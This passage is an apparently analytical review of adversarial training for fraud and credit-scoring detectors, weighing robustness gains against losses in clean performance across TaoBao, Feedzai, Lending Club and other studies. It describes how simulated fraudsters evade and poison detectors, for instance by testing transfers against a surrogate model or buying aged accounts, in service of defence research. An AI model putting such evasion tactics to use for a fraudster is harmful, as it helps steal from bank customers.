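In the simulation, a fraudster watches a victim's past transfers and plans new ones that match the victim's habits. The fraudster runs each planned transfer through a fraud detector they built and lowers the amount until the detector accepts it. If the bank accepts the transfer too, it enters the bank's training data as legitimate, so the attack combines evasion with poisoning. The next table shows the average amount stolen from 30 victims over eight weeks when the bank uses a neural network.

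| What the fraudster knows about the bank's detector | No defence | Image-style adversarial training | Training on simulated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €267,000 | €302,000 | €114,000 |
| Its features and retraining schedule | €276,000 | €266,000 | €97,000 |
| Everything | €502,000 | €473,000 | €326,000 |

Image-style adversarial training, which perturbs the features along the gradient, has no consistent effect. The 13% increase in the top row may well be due to chance, since the share of victims the bank protected also rose, from 59% to 66%.

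The defence in the last column is also a form of adversarial training, but it works much better. The bank takes real legitimate transfers, alters the fields a fraudster controls, keeps the altered transfers that its detector misses, and trains on them with the label "fraud". The results are therefore evidence against using gradient noise to create training examples, but not against adversarial training in general.

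In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (NDSS security conference, 2026), Tan, Zhao and colleagues also object to the size of the perturbations. They argue that fraudsters can falsify a feature by any amount they can afford, so robustness to small changes does not help. For example, fraudsters can buy older accounts to get around a feature that measures account age. An account about six months old costs around $42, compared with $21 for a new one.

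They tested this with a simulated fraudster who has a fixed sum to spend on falsifying features, each with its own cost. One of the detectors they compared was adversarially trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), a common iterative attack, within an L∞ budget of about 0.2. The table gives F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Dataset and attack budget | No defence | PGD adversarial training |
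|---|---|---|
| Card payments, cost 100 | 0.873 | 0.747 |
| Card payments, cost 500 | 0.283 | 0.696 |
| IEEE-CIS, cost 20 | 0.741 | 0.593 |
| IEEE-CIS, cost 100 | 0.419 | 0.565 |

These results do not support the claim that adversarial training is ineffective against unrestricted falsification. The detector with PGD training does worse when the fraudster has little to spend and much better when the fraudster has a lot. (The paper marks its F1 on card payments as a loss at every cost, but the figures show a gain from a cost of 300 upwards.)

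However, PGD training did not help on real transactions from a large payment company. The neural network's ROC AUC fell from 0.751 without a defence to 0.650 after PGD training, while F1 hardly changed (0.550 and 0.544). The test period, from November 2022 to January 2023, includes many ordinary transactions as well as a wave of attacks by fraudsters who had found flaws in the company's detector. The drop in AUC could therefore come from poor robustness, worse performance on untouched transactions, or both.

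The objection is convincing when the budget is a small, uniform limit on preprocessed features. In the example Fok and colleagues print, the attack lowers the payment by 2.20, delays it by 2.2 seconds and shifts each of 28 anonymised features by 2.2. Nobody knows what a fraudster would have to do to cause those shifts. Zeng and colleagues describe their L∞ budget as a stress test, not a model of the attacker's costs, and recommend adding budgets measured in money.

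TaoBao's L1 budget is less open to the objection, since 30 browsing actions are enough to give a blank account a shopping history. Feedzai's budget, which assigns costs to changes in the raw fields, addresses it more fully. A realistic test needs both validity rules to exclude impossible transactions and a cost-based budget to limit how much a fraudster can change.

We still have to decide how much a fraudster would spend. Tan and colleagues offer some evidence that this depends on profit. According to the payment company's statistics, over 60% of the fraudsters gave up buying new accounts to falsify features when accounts became more expensive. The company later deployed a detector that hides features at random, so a fraudster may pay to falsify a feature that the detector ignores. This raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20%, and daily attack attempts fell by 10 to 20%.

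A test should therefore extend at least to the budget at which fraud stops being profitable. Guo and colleagues do not estimate that point for TaoBao. If a service earned $1 per fake purchase and paid one cent per browsing action, it could afford up to 100 actions per purchase, twice the largest budget tested.

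## Clean average precision in the TaoBao experiment

Guo and colleagues report that the TaoBao detector's average precision (AP) on clean data was 0.892 before hardening and 0.890 after. They conclude that performance on the original test data "is not degraded". If they are right, TaoBao has little reason not to harden its detector. How well the two figures support their conclusion depends on how precise the figures are and on what AP leaves out.

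### The data and the comparison

The data covers all TaoBao transactions over 30 days. Guo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million frauds and 1.5 million benign transactions, sampled randomly from the first 25 days. They tested on 300,000 transactions sampled randomly from the last five days, with about one fraud for every 30 benign transactions, which works out to about 9,700 frauds.

Testing on later days is a strength of the design, because a deployed detector is also trained on past transactions and used on later ones. If the researchers had mixed the days, near-identical fake purchases from one campaign could have ended up in both the training and test sets, and a detector could have done well just by recognising them. Sampling the test transactions uniformly also keeps the real fraud rate, which AP depends on.

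The paper leaves out some details that could affect the comparison. It says the detector trained for 30,000 batches, but says only that adversarial training runs until it converges. If the hardened detector trained for longer, the extra training could have offset some of the average precision lost to hardening. The paper also doesn't mention a validation set, a third set of transactions for choosing settings such as γ, the weight of the attacked copies. If the researchers chose γ using test results, the 0.890 is slightly too high.

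They also do not explain how TaoBao decided which transactions were fraudulent. Any fraud that TaoBao never discovered counts as benign. A hardened detector may be better at spotting well-disguised frauds, but any it flagged that TaoBao had missed would count as false alerts. This error would make hardening look worse for clean average precision than it is.

The results tables list a clean AP of 0.890 for the hardened detector next to each of the nine test budgets. The repeated value is a single measurement, since the test attack's budget does not affect unattacked transactions.

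### How precise the figures are

Guo and colleagues report no repeated runs and no confidence intervals. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, give a simple formula for the standard error of an AP, which is the typical size of its random error:

√(AP · (1 − AP) / n)

Here n is the number of frauds, not transactions. The formula treats AP as a probability. If we choose a fraud at random and set the threshold at its score, AP is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen alert is a fraud. In simulations with 10% positives, the 95% intervals from this formula contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

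Applying the formula to TaoBao's figures gives a standard error of √(0.892 × 0.108 / 9,700), or about 0.003. This rough estimate is not from the TaoBao paper. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 0.886 to 0.898 for the original detector's AP and about 0.884 to 0.896 for the hardened detector's. The difference of 0.002 between the two APs is smaller than the standard error of either.

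Overlapping intervals do not prove that the two detectors are equally good, though. Both scored the same 300,000 transactions, so an unusually hard batch of frauds would lower both APs together and leave the difference almost unchanged. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains the same effect for medical tests given to the same patients. If each AP has a standard error s and the correlation between their random errors is ρ, the standard error of the difference is s · √(2(1 − ρ)). The correlation at TaoBao is unknown, but it matters a great deal:

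| Correlation between the two errors | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the change in AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045 | −0.011 to +0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.0032 | −0.008 to +0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.0014 | −0.005 to +0.001 |
| 0.98 | 0.0006 | −0.003 to −0.001 |

If the correlation were above about 0.95, the interval would exclude zero, making the loss of 0.002 statistically significant. The correlation could be that high, because the two networks use the same features and learn from the same transactions. The loss would still be tiny. If precision and recall at the alert threshold both fell by 0.002, TaoBao would miss about 19 more of the 9,700 frauds and raise 19 more false alerts.

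Anyone with the two sets of scores could settle this with a paired bootstrap, which *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses to compare models by PR-AUC:

1. Draw 300,000 transactions at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Compute both detectors' APs on this same sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat many times, for example 1,000.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

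Boyd and colleagues recommend drawing the frauds and the benign transactions separately, so that every sample has the same fraud rate. They also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few positives, but this should not be a serious problem with almost 10,000 frauds.

A larger concern is that the frauds are not independent. A service that promotes one item with hundreds of fake purchases produces similar transactions, which a detector tends to catch or miss together. If the 9,700 frauds carried only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the standard error of each AP would be about 0.010. Resampling whole sellers or campaigns would be safer than resampling single transactions.

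Resampling the test set also does not measure how much AP varies between training runs. The starting weights and the choice of norm are random, so a second run with the same settings would give a slightly different detector. If retraining typically changes AP by 0.002, this variation could account for the whole difference.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a way to compare two training methods. The researcher trains a model with each method many times, pairs the runs, and counts the share of pairs in which one method wins. Suppose the original procedure beat adversarial training in 12 of 20 pairs. Resampling the pairs would give a 95% interval from 40% to 80% for its true win rate, so even 20 runs of each method would not show which is better, and Guo and colleagues report only one run of each.

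Their data still rules out a large loss for this pair of detectors. Even assuming no correlation between the errors, the largest loss in the interval is 0.011, while a 4% fall in AP would be a loss of 0.036.

### What equal average precision can hide

An AP of 0.89 does not mean that the detector catches 89% of frauds. AI Singapore's *To Guard Against AI Attacks, First Think Like a Baddie*, an article based on an interview with Bo An, a co-author of the TaoBao work, mistakenly presents APs as detection rates when it reports that the attacks cut the share of malicious activity detected from 90% to 20%.

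Two detectors with the same AP can also have very different precision at the threshold in use. Suppose detector A has a precision of 0.95 until it has found 80% of the frauds, then averages 0.65 over the rest. Its AP is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89. Detector B has a precision of 0.89 throughout, so its AP is also 0.89. To catch 80% of TaoBao's 9,700 test frauds, A raises about 410 false alerts and B about 960. An operator who wanted to catch nearly all the frauds would prefer B.

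*A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* points out that when two models' curves cross like this, each model is better in a different range of risk. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, show that AP gives more weight than ROC AUC to the top of the ranking. AP therefore suits fraud detection better, but a gain further down the ranking can still offset a loss at the top. Guo and colleagues print precision-recall curves, but label none as the hardened detector's.

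AP is particularly insensitive to recall at very low false-positive rates. Suppose TaoBao could tolerate only 290 false alerts on the test set, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If hardening cut recall at that rate from 60% to 50%, the detector would miss about 970 more frauds. But precision would fall only from 95.2% to 94.3%, because the frauds caught would still far outnumber the false alerts. A modest gain in precision at higher recall could completely offset the loss in AP. Partial AUC, which Feedzai uses, would reveal the drop in recall.

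Hardening could also shift the scores without changing their order, which would leave AP unchanged. For example, if it doubled the odds that each score implies, a transaction that used to score 0.82 (odds of 4.5 to 1) would score 0.90 (9 to 1). An operator who kept the old threshold of 0.9 would then get more alerts. TaoBao can avoid this by choosing a new threshold for the hardened detector, but any other system that uses the scores as probabilities would also need adjusting.

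A stable average can also conceal a loss for one group of buyers. We can split AP into the part from blank accounts, which make up 66.8% of frauds, and the part from accounts with some history. Here is an invented example with the same overall APs as TaoBao's detectors:

| | Mean precision at frauds from blank accounts | Mean precision at other frauds | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 0.950 | 0.775 | 0.892 |
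| After hardening | 0.970 | 0.730 | 0.890 |

The detector gets noticeably worse at finding frauds from accounts with some history, which Guo and colleagues describe as the work of more sophisticated scripts. Overall AP hardly changes because the detector gets slightly better at finding the more common kind of fraud.

Honest customers could be affected unequally too. If 3.9% of the benign buyers in the test set have blank histories, as in the data overall, there are about 11,300 of them. Flagging another 1% of this group would raise the overall false-positive rate by only 0.04 percentage points. Buyers with few recorded interactions may be at more risk, because adversarial training exposes the network to many frauds that look like them. Guo and colleagues separate blank accounts from the rest when they attack the original detector, but they do not report clean performance for either group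 after hardening.

### How fraud frequency changes the cost

A small increase in false positives can be cheap on TaoBao and expensive for a bank, because precision depends on how common fraud is. If there are k benign transactions for every fraud, then

precision = recall / (recall + k × false-positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule, which Boyd and colleagues use to define the precision-recall curve. Suppose hardening leaves recall at 80% but raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. These values are probably close to TaoBao's. At a threshold where precision equals recall, the false-positive rate is (1 − recall) / 30, so 85% recall would give a rate of 0.5%.

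| | One fraud per 30 benign | One fraud per 1,000 benign |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at a false-positive rate of 0.5% | 84.2% | 13.8% |
| Precision at a false-positive rate of 0.6% | 81.6% | 11.8% |
| False alerts per 1,000 frauds caught, before | 188 | 6,250 |
| False alerts per 1,000 frauds caught, after | 225 | 7,500 |

The same change in the detector produces about 38 more false alerts per 1,000 frauds caught when there is one fraud per 30 benign transactions, and 1,250 more when there is one per 1,000. Yet precision falls by fewer percentage points when fraud is rarer, 2.0 compared with 2.6, because it was already so low. A drop of 0.002 in AP on TaoBao's data is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a bank with a much lower fraud rate would lose from the same adversarial training.

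### What the deployment adds

In a footnote to their conclusion about clean performance, Guo and colleagues mention that TaoBao adopted the procedure in November 2018. An earlier version of their paper gives the same clean APs but does not mention the adoption.

The deployment suggests that the people responsible for the detector found its clean performance acceptable. This is useful evidence because they could presumably see seller complaints, alert volumes and other figures that the paper leaves out. But it does not show that the loss was zero. An AP that can fall to about 0.2 under attack is a serious weakness, and TaoBao might reasonably have accepted a clean loss of 0.02 or more to fix it. The deployment was also only about six months old when the paper appeared in May 2019, and the footnote gives no results from it.

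Guo and colleagues' statement that performance "is not degraded" is therefore broader than their evidence. They found no measurable loss of AP on five days of TaoBao transactions, for one detector trained against an L1 budget of 30 and an L2 budget of 6. They did not vary the training budgets, so we do not know how much larger the budgets could be before clean AP falls.

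## Clean performance in other fraud and credit models

TaoBao's near-zero loss of clean performance was measured on one neural network and one kind of fraud. Researchers have since hardened models for card payments and loans, mostly against other kinds of perturbation budget, and some of those models lost much more clean performance. The best evidence of a real loss comes from Feedzai, which also used a company's own transactions and tested on later ones.

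### A measured loss on card payments

Melo and colleagues used data from a payment processing network. They kept every card with at least one fraudulent transaction and 5% of the cards without any, which gave about 180 million transactions. They then used only the roughly 34 million made without the physical card, since online payments are more prone to fraud. They trained on the first ten weeks, validated on the next four and tested on the last six.

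Feedzai hardens a detector that has already been trained. In each round, it attacks some of the training frauds, replaces the originals with the attacked versions, and adds trees until validation performance stops improving. The replaced frauds are only 5% of the training frauds in the chosen configuration, but TaoBao's procedure keeps every original fraud in the batch.

In the tuning runs, the loss in clean performance appeared small. Attacking a larger share of the frauds made the model robust sooner, but its final robustness was about the same and its clean performance was lower. In the configuration that performed best under attack, clean partial AUC on the validation data fell by about 0.005, or 1.0%.

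On the test data, the performance loss was 4 to 7%, and it was largest in the models trained against the strongest attacks. Even the smallest test loss was four times the validation loss, so stronger training attacks explain only part of the difference. The validation data was also used to decide when to stop adding trees and which configuration to keep, so results on it tend to be too good. The test weeks were also further from the training period, and the hardened trees' performance may have declined faster over time than that of the original ones.

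The conversion of 0.005 into 1.0% suggests that the percentages are relative. If so, partial AUC fell from 0.42 to between 0.39 and 0.40. Since this is an average recall, the hardened detector would miss about 20 to 35 more of every 1,200 frauds than the original at the same number of false alerts.

Random variation in the test sample can hardly explain this loss. If fraud was spread evenly over the 20 weeks, the test set has about 120,000 frauds, and a recall near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.0014. Even the smaller loss, 0.017, is 12 times that. Frauds on the same card are not independent, so the true standard error is larger, but not by enough to account for the loss. Melo and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so we cannot tell how much the loss varies between runs.

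Melo and colleagues tuned the tree algorithm's settings for the original detector and reused them for the hardened ones. Settings chosen for adversarial training might have kept more of the clean performance.

In return, the hardened models resisted attacks that cut the original detector's performance by about 30% and more aggressive ones that reduced it to chance. Models trained with budgets of 65 and 82 were about equally robust, because both budgets allow the same types of change. The model trained with a budget of 30, which rules out changing cards, did better than the others against small attacks.

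These figures give a rough idea of when hardening is worthwhile. The false-positive rate depends only on benign transactions, so partial AUC for a mixture of attacked and ordinary frauds is the weighted average of the values for each group. Suppose moderate attacks lower the original detector's partial AUC by 30% and don't affect the hardened one. Hardening then breaks even when the share of attacked frauds, times 0.30, equals the hardened detector's loss on clean data. That share is 13% for a clean loss of 4%, and 23% for a loss of 7%. If the attacks reduce the original detector to guessing, a share of 4 to 7% is enough. The real break-even points are somewhat higher, because the hardened detector also loses some performance under attack.

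### Small losses in credit scoring

A credit-scoring model estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. An applicant who misstates their income to get a loan is much like a fraudster, but defaults are far more common than card fraud. About 20% of the loans in the public data from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, ended in default.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained three models on 396,030 of these loans: a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a network that weighs the features against each other). For each hardened version, 80% of the training examples were clean and 20% attacked. The attacks could change only features under the applicant's control, such as income and debt:

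- **FGSM** takes one step along the sign of the gradient, within an L∞ budget of 0.1 on features scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **PGD** takes 40 smaller steps within the same budget.
- **DeepFool** looks for the smallest change that moves the loan across the model's decision boundary, with no fixed budget.
- **Salt-and-pepper noise** sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories, without using the model at all.

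A fifth version was trained on a mixture of all four. Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on about a tenth as many loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender. The table gives the ROC AUC on clean test data, averaged over five splits.

| Attack used in training | Lending Club: logistic | Lending Club: network | Lending Club: transformer | Prosper: logistic | Prosper: network | Prosper: transformer |
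|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.905 | 0.702 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| FGSM | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.695 | 0.705 | 0.699 |
| PGD | 0.898 | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.694 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| DeepFool | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.685 | 0.697 | 0.705 |
| Noise | 0.903 | 0.898 | 0.904 | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| Mixed | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.689 | 0.699 | 0.701 |

Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that mixed training preserves clean performance. On Lending Club, it lowers clean ROC AUC by only 0.002 to 0.004, but all 15 hardened models scored lower than the same models without hardening. In a second set of runs, 14 scored lower and one was equal. The size of each loss is less certain, because the network trained on PGD attacks scored 0.895 in one set of runs and 0.901 in the other, a difference as large as the biggest loss on Lending Club.

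The Prosper results are noisier. Mixed training lowered the logistic regression's score by 0.013 and the transformer's by 0.010, while the network's rose by 0.001. The standard deviation across the five splits was between 0.006 and 0.023 for these models, so the data is compatible with either no loss or a loss several times larger than on Lending Club.

The mixture also differs from TaoBao's because it combines different ways of searching for a perturbation, and neither of its two fixed-budget attacks uses the L1 or L2 norm.

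Leaked data may also have inflated the scores in the Lending Club column. In *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of hardened neural networks for tabular data, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy reached a ROC AUC of only about 0.72 on loans from the same lender. They warn that many prepared versions of this data leak the outcome into the features, which makes prediction trivial. A gap between 0.72 and 0.90 is hard to explain by better modelling. If the models rely heavily on a leaked feature that the attacks don't change, hardening would have little effect on the clean score. On Prosper, the same methods reach only about 0.70.

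### An L2 budget with five networks

Simonetto and colleagues come closer to the L2 part of TaoBao's setting because they also use an L2 budget, which they set at 0.5. Their library scales numerical features from 0 to 1 by default. On that scale, an attacker could move one feature by half its range, or four features by a quarter of theirs. TaoBao's L2 budget of 6 applies to whole browsing records, so the two numbers are not comparable.

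The Lending Club part of the benchmark has about 915,000 training loans and 305,000 test loans. The attacker cannot change the 19 features that the lender controls, and every attacked loan must satisfy rules such as the instalment formula. Testing starts with a fast gradient attack, then runs a slower evolutionary search on the loans where the first attack fails. The last two columns give the share of defaults that the model still catches under attack.

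| Network | Clean ROC AUC, standard | Clean ROC AUC, hardened | Caught under attack, standard | Caught under attack, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0.717 | 0.711 | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 0.714 | 0.713 | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 0.709 | 0.679 | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 0.722 | 0.656 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In these networks, greater robustness did not consistently come with a larger loss of clean performance. STG and TabNet had the largest clean losses but gained no robustness. TabTransformer and RLN gained more than 60 points under attack and lost 0.006 and 0.003 on clean data. VIME lost the least, but its 10.4% under attack is too low to be a useful defence.

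Adversarial training seems to have failed for STG and TabNet. Both networks learn to select features, and adversarial training apparently disrupted something in them. Much of STG's loss in clean performance was avoidable. When Simonetto and colleagues added synthetic loans to the training data, STG's clean ROC AUC after adversarial training was between 0.698 and 0.706, depending on how they generated the loans. This was at most 0.006 lower than with standard training on the same enlarged data.

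However, synthetic data does not help every model. It lowered the clean ROC AUC of the hardened RLN from 0.716 to between 0.704 and 0.710, and hurt TabTransformer similarly.

The order is nearly the same on the benchmark's data on phishing (fake web pages that steal passwords or bank details). Adversarial training lowered clean ROC AUC by 0.001 for VIME, by 0.007 for RLN and TabTransformer, by 0.024 for STG and by 0.039 for TabNet. STG's larger loss came with a gain in robustness this time, as the share of phishing pages it caught under attack rose from 58.0% to 90.0%.

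Comparing each network before and after hardening also leaves out any performance lost by using a network instead of another model. Boosted trees reached 0.723 on the Lending Club data without any defence. A lender that replaced them with the hardened RLN would lose 0.007, more than twice the loss from hardening RLN alone. Operators with good tree models may face this choice, because most adversarial training methods need gradients, which trees don't provide. Feedzai avoided it by hardening its trees directly.

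### Gains and losses that come from a moved threshold

Hardening a model can change how many alerts it raises, which can look like a change in its ability to detect fraud. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe the trade-off as "sometimes favourable" because their transformer's clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6% after training on FGSM attacks. But the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%.

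An average test split has about 12,300 defaults among 62,600 loans. The hardened transformer missed about 920 more of these defaults than the original model and wrongly flagged about 2,300 fewer good loans. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it rose. Raising the original model's threshold would have changed the errors in nearly the same way. ROC AUC does not depend on the threshold, and it fell from 0.905 to 0.901.

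In their main results, Simonetto and colleagues report that adversarial training raised TabTransformer's clean accuracy on Lending Club from 69.5% to 73.9%, but this figure covers only the loans that defaulted, so it is recall. Across all loans, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.0% and precision from 31.4% to 29.3%, because the adversarially trained model flagged more loans as likely defaults.

TabNet's phishing results are a more extreme case. Under attack, the hardened version catches 91.8% of phishing pages, up from 11.0% before hardening. On clean data, it catches 99.4% of phishing pages with a precision of 62.6%. Half the pages are legitimate, so it must also flag about 59% of the legitimate ones. Much of its apparent robustness therefore comes from flagging too many pages.

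This also affects Simonetto and colleagues' finding that, across all the benchmark's Lending Club models, the correlation between clean and robust performance rises from 0.15 with standard training to 0.76 with adversarial training. Clean and robust performance both appear to be measured as recall on defaults, and a model cannot catch more defaults under attack than it catches without one. An adversarially trained model that flags few loans therefore scores badly on both. Part of the correlation follows from this choice of measure, which makes it weaker evidence that robustness and clean performance go together in adversarially trained models.

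### Inferring clean performance from attacked data

Some studies report a hardened model's performance under attack but not on clean data. The attacked score is not a reliable lower limit on the clean score, even though an attack should only make performance worse. In the peer-to-peer lending results, the transformer with mixed training has a ROC AUC of 0.903 on clean loans and 0.979 under PGD.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts features by a fixed amount, which a model trained on such shifts learns to recognise. An attacked default then stands out more than an ordinary one. The scaling may make the shifts easy to recognise, because incomes in the raw data average $74,000 but run up to $8.7 million. Unless the researchers removed the highest incomes, a tenth of the range is about $870,000.

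The logistic regression results point to a more basic problem. For the model trained on FGSM attacks, ROC AUC rises from 0.898 on clean loans to 0.947 under FGSM, which could not happen if the attack were on the model itself. Because the model's score comes from a weighted sum, such an attack could only make defaults look safer. The attack leaves good loans alone (the share classified correctly is the same with and without it), so neither ROC AUC nor average precision could rise.

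The test attack therefore cannot have targeted the hardened model correctly. Most likely, the researchers computed it against the model trained on clean data, whose ROC AUC it does lower, from 0.904 to 0.862. A real attacker who studied the hardened model would choose different changes, so the reported robustness gains are probably too large. If the researchers also made the adversarial training examples in advance against the original model, the procedure was weaker than standard adversarial training, and a small loss of performance on clean data would be less surprising.

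The same caution applies to the defence results of Zeng and colleagues, who trained a small neural network on examples from a gradient attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of PR-AUC over three runs. The test attack on the first three datasets is the repaired and masked one.

| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
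| IEEE-CIS (online fraud) | 0.433 ± 0.033 | 0.412 ± 0.033 | 0.453 ± 0.023 |
| Lending Club (loan defaults) | 0.308 ± 0.003 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.316 ± 0.004 |
| Sparkov (simulated card fraud) | 0.626 ± 0.033 | 0.501 ± 0.033 | 0.577 ± 0.052 |
| Public card payments | 0.683 ± 0.189 | 0.598 ± 0.262 | 0.580 ± 0.225 |

On IEEE-CIS and Lending Club, the hardened network scores higher under attack than the undefended network does on clean data. If the attack works as intended, the hardened network's clean PR-AUC is at least as high as its attacked PR-AUC, so hardening did not lower clean performance on these two datasets and may have improved it. But Zeng and colleagues do not report the hardened network's clean scores, although they recommend reporting clean and robust PR-AUC together. If the network learned to recognise traces of the attack, its clean scores could be lower than those in the last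 column.

The IEEE-CIS difference is also too small to interpret. The hardened network leads by 0.020, less than the undefended network's standard deviation, and each test set has only about 410 frauds. The lead on Lending Club is 0.008, larger than the variation between runs. Each run uses the same data split for every defence, so comparing the defences run by run would be more precise than comparing their averages.

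On Sparkov, the hardened network scores 0.577 under attack, while the undefended network scores 0.626 on clean data. The attack may account for the whole difference, so hardening did not necessarily reduce clean performance. The public card-payment data has about ten frauds per test set, too few to support any conclusion.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems* (Kapdi, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, tested five kinds of model on IEEE-CIS against ten attacks. It concludes that TRADES, a form of adversarial training with separate terms for clean error and for stability under attack, can significantly improve robustness. A gain in robustness does not show how TRADES affects fraud alerts on clean data.

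*Adversarial Training–Based Deep Imbalanced Learning* reports that its method does better than other methods for rare classes on seven financial datasets and is more resilient to attack. This suggests that adversarially trained models can compete on clean data. However, the advantage could come from how the network handles rare classes, so isolating the effect of adversarial training requires comparing the same network with and without it.

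*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) evaluates credit and fraud models on both ranking and calibration (how closely the scores match real probabilities). Measuring calibration would reveal a general shift in the scores, which average precision does not detect.

### The size of the losses side by side

The studies use different measures, so their raw losses are hard to compare. A fall of 0.006 matters more for a model with a ROC AUC of 0.717 than for one at 0.90, because random scores give 0.5. Expressing each loss as a share of the model's advantage over random scores roughly corrects for this. TabTransformer's advantage on Lending Club falls from 0.217 to 0.211, a loss of 2.8%. On TaoBao, average precision exceeds the random level of about 0.032 by 0.860, so a fall of 0.002 is a loss of 0.2%. These percentages are still only roughly comparable, because partial AUC,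 average precision and ROC AUC give different weight to the top of the ranking.

By this measure, TaoBao's loss is among the smallest in these studies, and Feedzai's is not unusual. Mixed training on Prosper reduced the clean performance of two of the three models by a similar share, although these estimates are far less certain. Of the studies in the table, only Guo and colleagues' used both L1 and L2 budgets in training, so no other row directly replicates it.

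| Study and model | Training budget | L1 or L2? | Clean change | Share of advantage lost | Effect under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: TaoBao fake purchases, neural network | L1 of 30 and L2 of 6 on browsing records | Both | AP 0.892 to 0.890 | 0.2% | Lowest AP at the training budgets rises from 0.205 to 0.875 |
| Melo and colleagues: card payments, boosted trees | Custom costs, from 30 to 100 | Neither | Partial AUC down 4 to 7% from 0.42 | 4 to 7% | Avoids losses of about 30% or more |
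| Niewzwaag and colleagues: Lending Club, three models, mixed training | L∞ of 0.1, plus DeepFool and noise | Neither | ROC AUC down 0.002 to 0.004 | 0.5 to 1.0% | ROC AUC under PGD rises from 0.862–0.872 to 0.915–0.979, probably overstated |
| Niewzwaag and colleagues: Prosper, three models, mixed training | The same | Neither | ROC AUC between 0.013 lower and 0.001 higher | From 6.4% lost to 0.5% gained | ROC AUC under PGD rises from 0.587–0.666 to 0.692–0.758, probably overstated |
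| Simonetto and colleagues: Lending Club, TabTransformer, RLN and VIME | L2 of 0.5 | L2 | ROC AUC down 0.001 to 0.006 | 0.5 to 2.8% | Defaults caught rise from 0–8% to 10–70% |
| Simonetto and colleagues: Lending Club, STG and TabNet | L2 of 0.5 | L2 | ROC AUC down 0.030 and 0.066 | 14% and 30% | No gain |
| Zeng and colleagues: IEEE-CIS, Lending Club and Sparkov, neural network | L∞ of 0.1 | Neither | Not printed | Unknown | PR-AUC rises by 0.041, 0.211 and 0.076 |

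## Why the cost is small in some detectors and large in others

In the fraud and credit studies, hardening a model removed between 0.2% (TaoBao) and 30% (TabNet on loan data) of its advantage over random scores. Image research offers two explanations for such losses. One is that a robust model has to stop using information that the attacker can falsify. The other is that the loss comes from too little data or from the training method, so more data or a better method could avoid it. If the first explanation is right, a fraud detector should lose little when features the fraudster can't change already reveal most frauds, and lose much more when it needs features the fraudster can change.

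### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues prove their result on artificial data much like Tramèr and Boneh's, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class, −1 or +1, with probability p, for example 95%. Each weak feature has a variance of 1 and a mean of η in class +1 and −η in class −1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average lies three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier using only this average is right 99.9% of the time.

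An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature to the mean of the other class, and a classifier that averages those features is then wrong almost every time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

This conflict affects every classifier. If a classifier's clean error is e, its accuracy under attack is at most e · p / (1 − p), which is 19e for p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise this limit, because it follows from how the features relate to the classes.

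*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not always produce proper adversarial examples. Sometimes the strong feature already points to the wrong class, and the attack makes the weak features point to that class too. Anyone who saw only the changed features would then also choose the wrong class, so it is debatable whether the classifier has made a mistake.

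The objection is weaker for fraud detection. Whether a purchase is fake depends on what happened, not on how ordinary the buyer's history looks. Fraud data can therefore contain the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe, even if photographs rarely do.

### Separating clean error from boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

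robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong on clean data. Boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary within the budget. A detector that flags every transaction has no boundary error, because no change to a transaction can alter its decision, but its natural error is very high.

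Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's output for the clean example, y the true label, and x′ any version of the example within the budget. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows when an attack can change the model's output, and 1/λ sets how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with different values of 1/λ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

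| 1/λ | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | Photographs, clean | Photographs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
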